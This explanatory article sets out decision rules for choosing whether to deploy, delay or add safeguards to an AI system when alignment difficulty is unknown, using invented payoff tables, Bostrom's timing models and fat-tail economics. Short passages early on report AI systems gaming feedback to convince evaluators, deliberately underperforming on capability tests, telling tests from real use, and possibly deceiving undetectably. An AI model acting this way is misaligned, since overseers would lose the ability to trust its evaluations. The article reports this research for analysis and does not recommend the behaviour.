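# Robust decision rules for AI deployment when alignment difficulty is unknown

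## The choice between deploying, delaying and adding safeguards

Decision rules for AI deployment are methods for choosing whether and how to release a powerful AI system when nobody knows how hard it is to make such a system safe. The company that built the system, or a regulator with power over its release, can release it now, release it with added safeguards, or delay its release. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers several rules for making this choice, only some of which require probabilities. Different rules can lead the same decision-maker to different choices, even with the same facts.

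### Alignment and its difficulty

An AI system is aligned when it reliably pursues the goals its developers intend. Developers cannot write those goals in directly. Instead, they train a model, the mathematical core of the system, by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs score well on some objective, which usually captures only part of what they want. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis with more than 100 expert contributors, describes two ways this can go wrong. First, the goal that developers set may be a poor substitute for the one they have in mind. In one experiment, feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct without making them more accurate. Second, the model may learn the wrong goal from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect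 a coin that was always in the same spot, and when they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot.

The serious worry is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. Experts disagree widely about this risk. According to Bengio and colleagues, some think outcomes as bad as human extinction are plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first.

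Much of that disagreement concerns alignment difficulty, meaning how much work and what methods it takes to make an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. The essay *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* ranks difficulty by which technique would be enough. At level 1, powerful systems turn out well as long as nobody trains them towards plainly bad goals. At level 2, developers also need careful training on human ratings of the system's behaviour. From level 4 upward, good behaviour is not sufficient evidence of alignment, because a capable system that earns perfect marks from human raters has probably learned what raters like to see. Level 6 requires tools that inspect the model's internal workings, and at level 10 alignment is impossible. The scale doesn't measure the distances between levels, but the essay tentatively suggests that the steps from 5 to 6 and from 7 to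 8 are especially large.

*Core views on AI safety* (2023), by Claude's developer Anthropic, divides the same spectrum into three kinds of scenario. In optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are largely sufficient. In intermediate ones, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In pessimistic ones, the problem is essentially unsolvable. The statement adds that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like the optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, which matters a great deal for any decision about release.

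Hidden difficulty here means the case in which alignment has failed but available tests and ordinary use look reassuring until late. One reason this can happen is that, as *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* points out, a technique too weak to solve the problem will still make a system appear aligned in the short term if it works at all. We would expect polite, helpful answers both after successful training and after training that improved only surface behavior.

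The other reason is that models can often tell a test from real use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists this as one of the things that make test results less trustworthy. In some experiments that Bengio and colleagues review, models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after experimenters told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.

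Some signs of how difficult alignment is may be observable. *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, a sequel to the ten-level essay, tries to work out what people should expect to see at different levels, from simple reward hacking (scoring well through a loophole without doing the task) to deception. But the signs get harder to detect as alignment gets harder, because an engineer can find a loophole in a coding task, while successful deception leaves no evidence to find.

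### Three options and what each gives up

Real release decisions involve more than three options. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, mention gradual release, gated access, further mitigation, halting a deployment and recalling a model already on the market. Most of these are versions or mixtures of deploying, delaying and adding safeguards.

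Deploying now means releasing the system with the protections it already has. Users benefit immediately in medicine, research, education and ordinary work, but the developer gives up the chance to find faults before people depend on the system. Faults are harder to repair after release, partly because repairs disrupt everyone who has built on the system.

Deploying with safeguards means releasing the system under tighter limits and closer monitoring. The developer might keep it away from power grids and payment systems, or withhold permission to run code or move money. These restrictions make the system less useful; for example, an agent barred from spending money to prevent theft also cannot book a flight. Safeguards also take time and money to build, and a company under competitive pressure has reason to trim them.

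Delaying means holding the system back while testing and safety research continue. In the meantime, people who would have benefited from the system go without it. Bengio and colleagues note that a company that postpones a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors, and that countries face a similar trade-off. If a careless rival releases a comparable system during the delay, the public faces much of the danger that the delay was meant to avoid.

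In this debate, "waiting" can mean delaying deployment or delaying intervention. Bengio and colleagues use the second sense when they describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A regulator who waits in this sense lets deployment go ahead rather than delaying it.

The choice between deploying, delaying and adding safeguards is hard mainly because developers do not know how difficult alignment is. A developer who knew alignment was easy would have little reason to withhold a useful system, while one who knew it was very hard would have little excuse for releasing it. The same strategy can be beneficial if alignment is easy and, at the extreme, catastrophic if it is hard.

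### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

Which decision rules a chooser can use depends on the degree of uncertainty. An insurer with decades of fire records faces risk, meaning that it does not know which house will burn but knows the probabilities well enough to set a premium. Under ambiguity, the evidence only narrows a probability to a range, say between 1% and 20%, and gives no reason to favour any figure within it. Many people dislike ambiguity for its own sake. In a discussion of climate economics, *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes an ambiguity-averse person as someone who prefers an option with known odds to one with unknown odds.

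*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study from the American research organisation RAND, uses the term "deep uncertainty" for situations where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the model of how the main forces interact, the probabilities to put into it, or the value of the possible outcomes. Disagreement about values is a large subject of its own, so deep uncertainty here means only that the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the model linking actions to outcomes.

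Alignment difficulty seems to fit that description. Ziosi and colleagues cite the absence of relevant historical data as an obstacle to measuring the risk of loss of control. Experts also have no agreed model, since they differ over what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will use them. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the problem to how developers make these systems. Aircraft engineers work from a design that explains what each part does, but AI developers have no such design, and they can't be certain from watching a model in the laboratory how it will behave elsewhere.

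Weak evidence for loss of control does not show that optimists about alignment are right. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of existing evaluations, rates the current case for loss of control as weak, but attributes this to immature evaluation methods and explicitly does not conclude that the risk is low.

Some analysts still insist on using probabilities, and they have a case. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) criticises the habit of citing the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished measurable from unmeasurable uncertainty, to argue that probability has no place in the unmeasurable kind. A century of work on probability has followed Knight, and the paper judges that people often reject probabilities for unsound reasons, though it does not hold that probability is always the answer. On one common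 view, a probability is a degree of belief, which a person can hold without a long run of past cases and revise as evidence comes in. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) takes a similar approach to delegating decisions to an AI system, in which the person in charge weighs the system's superior competence against its possible misalignment, using her own beliefs about both.

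Touzet and colleagues add practical reasons for estimating risk numerically. Numbers let decision-makers rank dangers and weigh them against benefits, and they show at which step of an accident a safeguard would help most. Analysts can also state how confident they are in an estimate and check it against incidents and test results as these accumulate. But Touzet and colleagues warn of quantitative bias, the tendency to give a figure too much weight because it looks precise, and Ziosi and colleagues share this concern.

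Another argument is that any choice about deployment involves an judgment about probability, even if only implicitly. A company that releases a system acts as if disaster were unlikely enough to accept, whether or not it ever writes down a number. This seems right, but it does not tell anyone which probability to use, because the same decision is compatible with many. The argument also applies to only one decision-maker at a time. A developer, its critics and a regulator may each hold a definite probability and still have no shared figure on which to base a public decision, so deep uncertainty in the sense of disagreement would remain.

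### The example table

A small invented example illustrates the problem. It has three states, which are ways the world might be that the decision-maker cannot control or observe in time. In the easy state, the developer's existing methods have aligned the system. In the second state, those methods have fallen short, but added safeguards are enough to contain the failures. In the hidden hard state, alignment has failed, the tests look fine, and safeguards only limit the damage. These states resemble Anthropic's three scenarios but do not match them exactly. In particular, the hidden hard state requires only that alignment has failed undetected in this case, not that it is impossible.

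Each row of the table is an option. Each cell holds a payoff, a single number that measures how well the option turns out in that state, counting benefits and harms on the same scale. A positive payoff means the benefits outweigh the harms.

| Option | Easy | Safeguards suffice | Hidden hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Deploy now | 100 | -100 | -400 |
| Deploy with safeguards | 80 | 60 | -160 |
| Delay | 20 | 10 | -100 |

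All nine numbers are made up. They illustrate how the rules work and estimate nothing about any actual system.

In the easy state, deploying now brings the full benefit of 100. Safeguards turn out to be unnecessary, and their restrictions reduce the benefit by a fifth, to 80. Delaying brings only 20, because the benefits come late and rivals have used the time.

Where safeguards suffice, deploying now gives -100 because the system fails in ways that safeguards would have contained, and the harm exceeds the good. Deploying with safeguards gives 60, which is less than in the easy state because there are now real failures to contain. Delaying gives 10 because it avoids most of the harm but also forgoes most of the benefit.

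In the hidden hard state, every option leads to a loss. Deploying now leads to a loss of 400, because people come to rely widely on the system before anyone has reason to distrust it. Safeguards reduce the loss to 160 by restricting what the system can reach, but they cannot stop every failure their designers did not foresee. Delaying still leads to a loss of 100, because a rival may release a similar system in the meantime, or the developer may run further tests, find nothing wrong and release the system anyway.

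Each payoff is an average over the possible outcomes within its state. The -100 for delay averages cases in which the extra months expose the fault and little harm follows with cases in which they expose nothing and the harm is far greater than 100. So -400 is the worst number in the table, but worse outcomes are possible. A strict believer in deep uncertainty could fairly object that this averaging already relies on probabilities. The table leaves out uncertainty within each state to isolate uncertainty about which state is the true one.

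Each column of the table has a different best option: deploying now in the easy state, deploying with safeguards where safeguards suffice, and delaying in the hidden hard state. If one option were best in every state, the chooser could take it without considering probabilities. The chooser also can't rule out any option as inferior in every state, since each is best in one. Counting the states in which one option beats another doesn't settle the choice either. Safeguards beat immediate deployment in two of the three states, but that would matter little to someone nearly certain of the easy state, and an analyst could change the count by splitting one state into two.

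The chooser therefore needs a rule. There are five main candidates:

- Expected value asks for the option with the highest average payoff, weighting each state by its probability.
- Expected value with fat-tailed losses asks for the same average when extreme losses stay likely enough to dominate it, or to make it infinite.
- Maximin asks for the option whose worst payoff is best.
- Minimax regret asks for the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the gap, in a given state, between an option's payoff and that of the best option for that state.
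- Robust decision making, which Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, present as an alternative to planning around a best-estimate future, asks the chooser to test options over many simulated futures, find where each one fails and revise it.

In this table, the best option depends on the decision rule. If the probabilities strongly favour the easy state, each of the three options ranks first under at least one rule.

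## Expected value: weighing catastrophe against the cost of waiting

To calculate expected values in the example, the chooser needs a probability for each state. Suppose there is a 95% chance of the easy state, a 4% chance that safeguards suffice and a 1% chance of the hidden hard state. These base probabilities, like the payoffs, are invented. Deploying now then has an expected value of 0.95 × 100 − 0.04 × 100 − 0.01 × 400 = 87, compared with 76.8 for deploying with safeguards and 18.4 for delaying. A chooser who maximises expected value therefore deploys now.

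Delay does badly because it loses so much in the easy state, which is the most likely. There it scores 80 points less than deploying now, or 76 after weighting by probability. It scores 110 points more where safeguards suffice and 300 more in the hidden hard state, but those gains add up to only 7.4 after weighting. Safeguards come much closer to matching immediate deployment, losing 19 weighted points in the easy state and gaining 8.8 in the other two.

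The ranking changes if hidden difficulty is more likely. If p is the probability of the hidden hard state, "safeguards suffice" stays at 4%, and any increase in p comes out of the easy state, then deploying now is worth 92 − 500p, safeguards 79.2 − 240p and delay 19.6 − 120p. Safeguards become preferable to deploying now once p exceeds about 4.9%, about five times the base figure. Delay becomes preferable to safeguards only above about 50%, about fifty times the base figure.

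### The case for averaging

One argument for maximizing expected value is that people who don't can end up working against themselves. Suppose a company prefers deploying now to deploying with safeguards, and then learns that a regulator will toss a coin to decide whether to ban the system outright. The company's preference matters only if the system is allowed, so it would be odd for the possibility of a ban to change it. If the preference did change, the company would plan before the toss to deploy with safeguards, then abandon that plan if the system was allowed, and it might pay to switch both times.

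Decision theorists call the principle behind this example independence. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone who meets this condition and three others chooses as if maximising the expected value of some numerical scale, called utility. The other three are that the person can rank any two options, that the rankings never run in a circle, and that no outcome is so good or bad that a small enough probability of it can't be outweighed. The theorem leaves the shape of the utility scale open, so a very cautious person can also meet the conditions. It also takes the probabilities as given. Critics of expected value usually reject one of the four conditions, most often independence or the last one.

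A second argument for expected value is that it uses all the evidence, including evidence well short of proof. Suppose testers find a warning sign that is six times as likely in the hidden hard state as in either of the other two. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, raises the chance of hidden difficulty from 1% to about 5.7%. The expected value of deploying now falls to 63.8 and that of safeguards to 65.5, so the chooser switches to safeguards. A rule based only on payoffs would lead to the same choice before and after the warning, unless the warning ruled out a state.

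The third argument is that expected value treats the harms of acting and the harms of waiting alike. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) applies this argument to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that such a system might cure. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for severe heart disease. The operation might kill the patient at once, but refusing it is also dangerous, and that danger builds up every day. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which some critics use, because not playing roulette is perfectly safe.

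These are good arguments for averaging, but the lack of shared probabilities remains a problem. Suppose a company puts the probability of hidden difficulty at 3% and a regulator puts it at 7%. They agree on every payoff in the example and still choose differently. A defender of expected value can reply that the stakes are small, since whichever of them is wrong loses only about 5 points on average. That reply works when both estimates are close to the switching point, but it is much weaker when one side's estimate is 1% and the other's is 50%.

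### How long to wait for a safer launch

So far delay has been a single option with a fixed payoff. In practice a developer can wait a month or thirty years, and the wait may make the launch safer. The problem then involves both state risk, which builds up with time spent at a capability level, and step risk, which comes with each advance in capability. Bostrom cites a minimalist model, published by Binder in 2021, that trades one against the other.

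Let h be the background hazard, the yearly rate at which other disasters would wipe out humanity. Let r be the risk that a launch goes fatally wrong, and suppose that safety research makes r fall at a proportional rate g. A successful launch ends all further danger, a failed one ends everything, and the planner cares only about the chance of success. The chance of surviving until time t is e^(−ht), so the chance of success from launching at that time is

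e^(−ht) × (1 − r).

Waiting slightly longer has a cost and a benefit. The cost is h(1 − r), the rate at which disaster strikes first, multiplied by the chance that the launch would have worked. The benefit is gr, the speed at which the launch risk is falling. The planner should wait while the benefit is larger and launch when the two are equal:

gr = h(1 − r), which gives r = h / (g + h).

Suppose the launch risk starts at 30% and falls by 10% a year. With a background hazard of 2.5% a year, the planner launches after about 4 years, when the risk reaches 20%. With a hazard of 0.1%, the planner waits about 34 years, until the risk is about 1%. Waiting raises the chance of success from 70% to 72% in the first case and to about 96% in the second.

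The right value for h depends on whose survival counts. A yearly hazard of 2.5% is about right for a person with 40 years left to live, but far too high for the human species. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) suggests that humanity could expect to last at least a few hundred thousand years if it faced only natural risks, and that nuclear and biological weapons might shorten this by a factor of ten to a hundred. A hazard of 0.01% a year falls within that range and would lengthen the wait to about 57 years. Planners who agree about AI can therefore differ by decades on how long to wait, depending on whether they are trying to save the people now alive or the species.

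Competition can strengthen the case for launching sooner. If there were a 10% yearly chance that a careless competitor would launch a fatal system, and a successful launch would prevent that, the acceptable risk would rise to at least 50%. A developer facing a 30% risk would then launch at once. The same formula can therefore favor waiting or racing, depending on what h includes.

If safety research makes no progress, g is zero and the model's acceptable risk is 100%, so the planner launches immediately however dangerous the system is. This odd result arises because the model gives no value to the years people live before the launch, so waiting has no benefit.

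### Bostrom's models

Bostrom does count those years. He measures outcomes in years of life for people who already exist, a restriction that philosophers call a person-affecting view. The simplest version of his model compares launching now with never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, medicine might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

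(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when x is below about 97%. More generally, let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of life before and after. Launching is then better when x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀).

The 97% figure depends on a 35-fold gain in lifespan. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good. The figure also comes from comparing a launch with never launching, which is the least attractive form of waiting. A person who would accept a 90% risk today rather than never launch might still much prefer a 10% risk in fifteen years.

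The next version therefore lets the launch date vary. If the risk starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r, which here means the speed of safety progress, the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if that comes out negative. The risk remaining at launch is (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), which is almost Binder's threshold with ordinary mortality as the background hazard. When safety improves by 10% a year, it comes to about 19%.

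The table lists selected optimal delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. At a 3% discount rate, the planner gives a year of life 3% less weight for each year it lies in the future.

| Yearly fall in risk | Discount rate | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| None | 3% | Launch now | Launch now | Never | Never |
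| 1% | 0 | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 1% | 3% | Launch now | Launch now | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
| 10% | 0 | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 10% | 3% | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| 50% | 0 | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 50% | 3% | 7.5 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The longest waits come when the starting risk is high and safety research is slow but still useful. Waits are shorter when progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the work is soon done.

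Discounting matters most when progress is slow. It usually favours waiting, because it reduces the value of centuries of extra life but barely changes the weight given to the danger of dying soon. The effect can reverse if life after the launch would be much better than life now, because an impatient planner also dislikes postponing the improvement. With a 3% discount rate, 10% yearly progress and a 50% starting risk, making life after launch twice as good cuts the best delay from 11.3 years to 6.7. But at the same discount rate and rate of progress, even an infinitely good outcome would not justify launching at once if the starting risk were above about 34%, because a short wait would improve the odds of reaching that outcome.

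Bostrom also allows for risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them, which suggests that they value each added year less as life gets longer. Using a curve based on health economics studies to represent this, he finds longer but broadly similar delays. In the case just described, the delay rises from 6.7 to 8.4 years. Applied to the simplest model, the same curve would lower the 97% threshold only to about 93%.

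A more elaborate version separates the time before researchers can build an advanced system from a pause between building it and deploying it. Bostrom expects safety work to speed up once researchers can examine the actual system. He assumes that the risk falls by 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, by 25% a year for the following year, and then by 5% or 10% a year for five years before slowing further. If the system already exists and the starting risk is 20%, the best pause is 1.3 years. If developers can also control the first period, it is often best to shorten it and wait after the system is built, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In a further version, developers can adjust the launch date in response to test results.

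The idea of pausing late is plausible, since people can learn things from a finished system that they can't learn from its predecessors. The exact lengths deserve less trust, because the recommended pauses cluster at 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years, exactly when the assumed rate of safety progress drops. Someone who expected the early burst of progress to last three years would get a different pause, and no one has measured the rate of safety progress to show which assumption is right.

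### Objections and replies

Most published criticism concerns the decision to count only existing people. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view is not his full position but may be part of a more complicated one, and that its implications are worth working out separately. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might be born in future millennia. The commenter answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

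The critic seems to be right about that, and a small concession to future people changes the results greatly. Another commenter asked what would happen if people were willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a 20% starting risk and 10% yearly progress, the delay rose from 8 months to 11 years. By Bostrom's formula, the launch risk would then be about 6% instead of 19%, and existing people could still expect about 1,000 years of life. The case for an early launch therefore requires both a strong concern for people alive today and almost no concern for anyone else.

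Another objection is that quality-adjusted life years leave out much of what people want. Haggstrom argues in *Full speed ahead!* that most people would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. Many also care about their descendants, or about humanity continuing. Bostrom expects concern for relatives to roughly cancel out, because grandparents who would wait for the sake of the young are balanced by young people who would hurry for the sake of the old. That works for relatives who are already alive, but it does not cover a wish for humanity to continue.

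Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom never discusses consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence. When a commenter made the related point that the surgery comparison replaces the patient with a social planner, Bostrom replied that someone can analyse the trade-offs without settling who should decide. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but the surgery comparison is still weaker than it looks, because a heart patient chooses a risk only for themselves, while a company that launches superintelligence chooses it for everyone, including those who would have refused.

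Other critics say the analysis omits alternatives. Medical research, perhaps with the help of narrower AI, might extend life without superintelligence, and preserving people's brains might let some of them wait. Bostrom agrees that progress on either would justify waiting longer. In one of his modeled scenarios, with an 80% starting risk, a sharp fall in ordinary mortality lengthens the best pause from 6.3 years to 18. He doubts that either will help soon, because longevity research has moved slowly and very few people sign up for preservation. But he does not estimate how likely a breakthrough is, so his main results don't account for one, even though he accepts that it could change them.

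The models also treat death as the worst possible outcome. One commenter raised the possibility that a few powerful people would control the system and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Expected value calculations can include such an outcome, but including it changes the thresholds. If a failed launch were as bad as 1,400 years of good life are good, the 97% limit in the simplest model would fall to about 49%, and it would keep falling as the possible loss grew.

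Bostrom draws no particular policy from the models. They give the best deployment date for a planner who controls that date, and no such planner exists. Real pauses can also go wrong, for example by moving development to less careful countries or by lasting long after they have stopped being useful. These possibilities count against careless pauses, and they also limit how directly the calculations apply to an actual decision.

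### When the benefit is wealth

In Bostrom's models, the benefit of a successful launch is mostly extra years of life. Economists have also asked how much risk is worth taking for extra income. Bostrom summarises a 2024 paper by the economist Charles Jones in which a planner chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The planner's best choice depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

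Economists use a number, θ, to measure the curvature of utility. When θ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. When θ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and total utility approaches an upper limit.

A simplified calculation shows why θ matters so much. Suppose that the AI raises consumption by 10% a year at a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and that the planner cares only about the standard of living at the time the AI is stopped. The planner should stop the AI once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because 1% of the first then equals 10% of the second. If this ratio starts at six and θ is 1, it reaches ten after 40 years, with an accumulated extinction risk of about 33%. If θ is 2, it reaches ten after about four and a half years, with an accumulated risk of about 4%. Growth makes people more cautious because they have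 more to lose and less to gain from further growth.

Growiec and Prettner study a related gamble, in which an AI takes over the main decisions in the economy. If its goals match human interests, consumption grows by perhaps 30% a year, compared with 1.75% without such a system. If they don't, everyone dies at once. The planner discounts the future at 3% a year and accepts the gamble if the chance of extinction is below a limit that depends on θ. The limit is 45% when θ is 1, 0.28% when θ is 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, and about 1 in 87,000 when θ is 2. When θ is 0.7, the good outcome has infinite value, so the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction.

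The direction of this result is convincing, but the size of the drop depends heavily on where the utility scale starts. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a minimum level of consumption, below which a person dies. Their thresholds imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum. With θ equal to 1.5, people today would already have more than 99.5% of the highest utility that wealth could bring, so hardly any risk could be worth taking for the rest. If today's consumption were 100 times the minimum, the same formula would put the limit at about 6%, and at ten times the minimum it would be about 20%. The 0.28% figure therefore depends on how good life is assumed to be now as much as on risk aversion.

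Growiec and Prettner advise caution for a different reason. Their single number θ describes both how people feel about risk and how they spread consumption over time, and economists usually estimate it from individual choices. Nobody knows whether it also describes how humanity should treat a risk of extinction. Growiec and Prettner add that a few political leaders or company heads will probably make the decision, and that such people may be far more willing to gamble than the public.

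Even with θ equal to 1, their planner would also give up about 87% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. The same planner would accept a 45% risk if the only alternative were to do without the technology. The risk someone would accept in a single gamble is therefore a poor guide to how much they should spend on reducing it. Even if a developer calculates that deploying a system is better than abandoning it, further safety work may still be worth the cost.

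Bostrom maximises expected utility and allows for risk aversion, as do Growiec and Prettner. But their limits on acceptable risk differ by a factor of hundreds, mainly because they disagree about what a successful launch would bring. Bostrom puts no ceiling on the value of a longer life, so a lifespan 35 times as long is still worth many times as much as an ordinary one. A vastly higher income, by contrast, adds almost nothing once utility is close to its ceiling. According to Bostrom, Jones also finds that the planner tolerates much more risk when AI lowers death rates as well as raising incomes.

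The estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe that Growiec and Prettner collect run from below 0.01% to above 95%. A planner with their preferred θ of 1.5 who expects only faster growth would refuse the gamble at almost any of those probabilities, so the disagreement among forecasters hardly matters. With θ equal to 1, the 45% limit falls in the middle of the range, and the decision depends on which forecaster the planner believes.

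## Expected value when losses have fat tails

The calculations so far assumed a fixed loss from hidden difficulty, but nobody knows how large the loss would be. If it could be ten or a thousand times larger, the expected loss must include those cases, and how much they add depends on how quickly probability falls as losses grow.

### Thin and fat tails

The tail of a probability distribution is the part that covers extreme values. In a thin tail, probability falls at least exponentially, so a run of equal steps outward soon makes extreme values negligible. In a fat tail it falls more slowly. The standard example is the Pareto distribution. For a quantity k that is never below 1, it sets the chance of exceeding any value x at

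x^(−a).

The exponent a is the tail index, and a lower index means a fatter tail. With an index of 1, a loss twice as large is half as likely, however large the loss already is.

Two distributions can give similar probabilities for ordinary outcomes but very different ones for extreme outcomes. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) compares two distributions for global warming over this century, both of which put the chance of at least 4.5°C at about 10%. The chance of 20°C or more is 0.0045% under the thin-tailed distribution and 1.7% under the fat-tailed one, almost 400 times as high.

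*Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) describes a test for whether a tail matters. A planner decides how far from a fault line people may build, counting only earthquakes that happen at least once a century. The planner then repeats the analysis, adding thousand-year earthquakes, then ten-thousand-year ones, and so on. Usually the safe distance eventually stops changing. If it keeps growing, for instance from 200 metres to 400 to 1,000, no distance is best. Nordhaus calls this strong tail dominance.

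### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that beliefs about unprecedented disasters tend to have fat tails because people have little data about them. He called the central result of his 2009 paper, *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the dismal theorem.

Let C be consumption about two centuries from now, net of all damage, with today's consumption set at 1. Let y be the logarithm of C, so y falls without limit as C approaches zero. Weitzman uses a utility function with constant risk aversion η, which measures the same kind of curvature as θ in the growth models. An extra unit of consumption is then worth C^(−η), or e^(−ηy), which rises steeply as people get poorer.

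Suppose first that y follows a normal distribution with a known mean and spread. An extra unit is extremely valuable when y is very low, but the distribution's thin tails make such values so improbable that the unit's average value is finite.

Now suppose the spread, s, is unknown and an analyst has to estimate it from n past observations. A limited set of observations can never rule out that s is much larger than it looks. Averaging over the possible values of s turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, which looks similar in the middle but has fat tails. On a Student-t curve with five degrees of freedom, which corresponds to about six observations, a result five units below the centre has a chance of about 1 in 500, compared with about 1 in 3.5 million on a normal curve.

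Far out in the bad tail, probability falls as a power of the distance from the centre, while the value of an extra unit rises exponentially. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the average value of an extra unit is infinite. More data raises that power, but no finite amount of data makes the probability fall exponentially.

To keep the model finite, Weitzman puts a floor under consumption. The floor depends on how much society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction, much as economists infer the "value of a statistical life" from what people pay to reduce their own risk of death. The theorem states that as this value grows without limit and the floor sinks towards zero, the expected value of one extra, certain unit of future consumption also grows without limit. It requires the following conditions:

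- The logarithm of consumption equals a known mean plus an unknown spread s multiplied by a random shock. The shock's distribution has a known shape, which may itself be thin-tailed.
- The analyst learns about s only from a finite number of independent observations.
- The analyst's starting belief about s is proportional to some power of s, so it does not fall faster than every power as s grows.
- Relative risk aversion stays above some positive number as consumption approaches zero.
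- Nothing stops consumption from falling arbitrarily close to zero.

Strictly, the theorem is about the value of extra consumption. An infinite expected loss means that expected utility itself falls to minus infinity, which also requires η to be greater than 1.

Weitzman lists "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen other possible catastrophes of this kind, but he considers climate change more worrying than any of them.

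### The example with an uncertain loss

In the example, we can represent uncertainty about the size of the loss by multiplying all three hidden-hard payoffs by an uncertain factor, k. At the base probabilities, deploying now is worth 91 − 4k, deploying with safeguards 78.4 − 1.6k, and delaying 19.4 − k. Only the average of k matters here. Deploying now is best when that average is below 5.25, deploying with safeguards is best between 5.25 and about 98, and delaying is best above that.

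If k follows a Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and index a, its mean is a/(a − 1) when a > 1 and infinite otherwise.

| Tail index of k | Mean of k | Deploy now | Deploy with safeguards | Delay | Best option |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 2 | 2 | 83 | 75.2 | 17.4 | Deploy now |
| 1.2 | 6 | 67 | 68.8 | 13.4 | Deploy with safeguards |
| 1.01 | 101 | -313 | -83.2 | -81.6 | Delay |
| 1 or below | Infinite | -∞ | -∞ | -∞ | None |
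| 1, with k capped at 1,000 | 7.9 | 59.4 | 65.7 | 11.5 | Deploy with safeguards |

In the last row, any multiplier above 1,000 counts as 1,000, which gives a mean of 1 + ln 1,000.

Expected value cannot rank three options that all have infinite expected losses. One solution is to average the difference between two options instead of averaging each option separately. Delay beats safeguards by 0.6k − 59 points, and the average of that difference is infinite when the tail index is 1 or below, so delay wins. Another solution is to add the option of cancelling, or never deploying the system, which is worth -5 in every state. When the index is 1 or below, cancelling is the only option with a finite expected value. Even when the mean is finite, cancelling beats safeguards once the mean exceeds about 52, and delay is never the best choice if cancelling is available. But the value of cancelling is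 fixed at -5 only if cancelling removes all exposure to the danger. If a rival could still release a similar system, cancelling would have a fat tail too.

### Whether the conditions hold

Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, replies that the infinite loss arises only under limited conditions. In his 2010 paper, he shows this with a simpler model where very low consumption follows a Pareto distribution. The average loss is then infinite only if the tail is fat enough for the degree of risk aversion. In Weitzman's model, the logarithm of consumption has a fat tail, so the tail of the loss is fatter than any Pareto tail, like a tail index of zero in the example.

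To see how fat real tails are, Nordhaus collected data on ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The tail index was about 4.2 for falls of more than roughly 15%, and about 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. He concludes that with an index of 3, the result would be infinite only if risk aversion were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally find.

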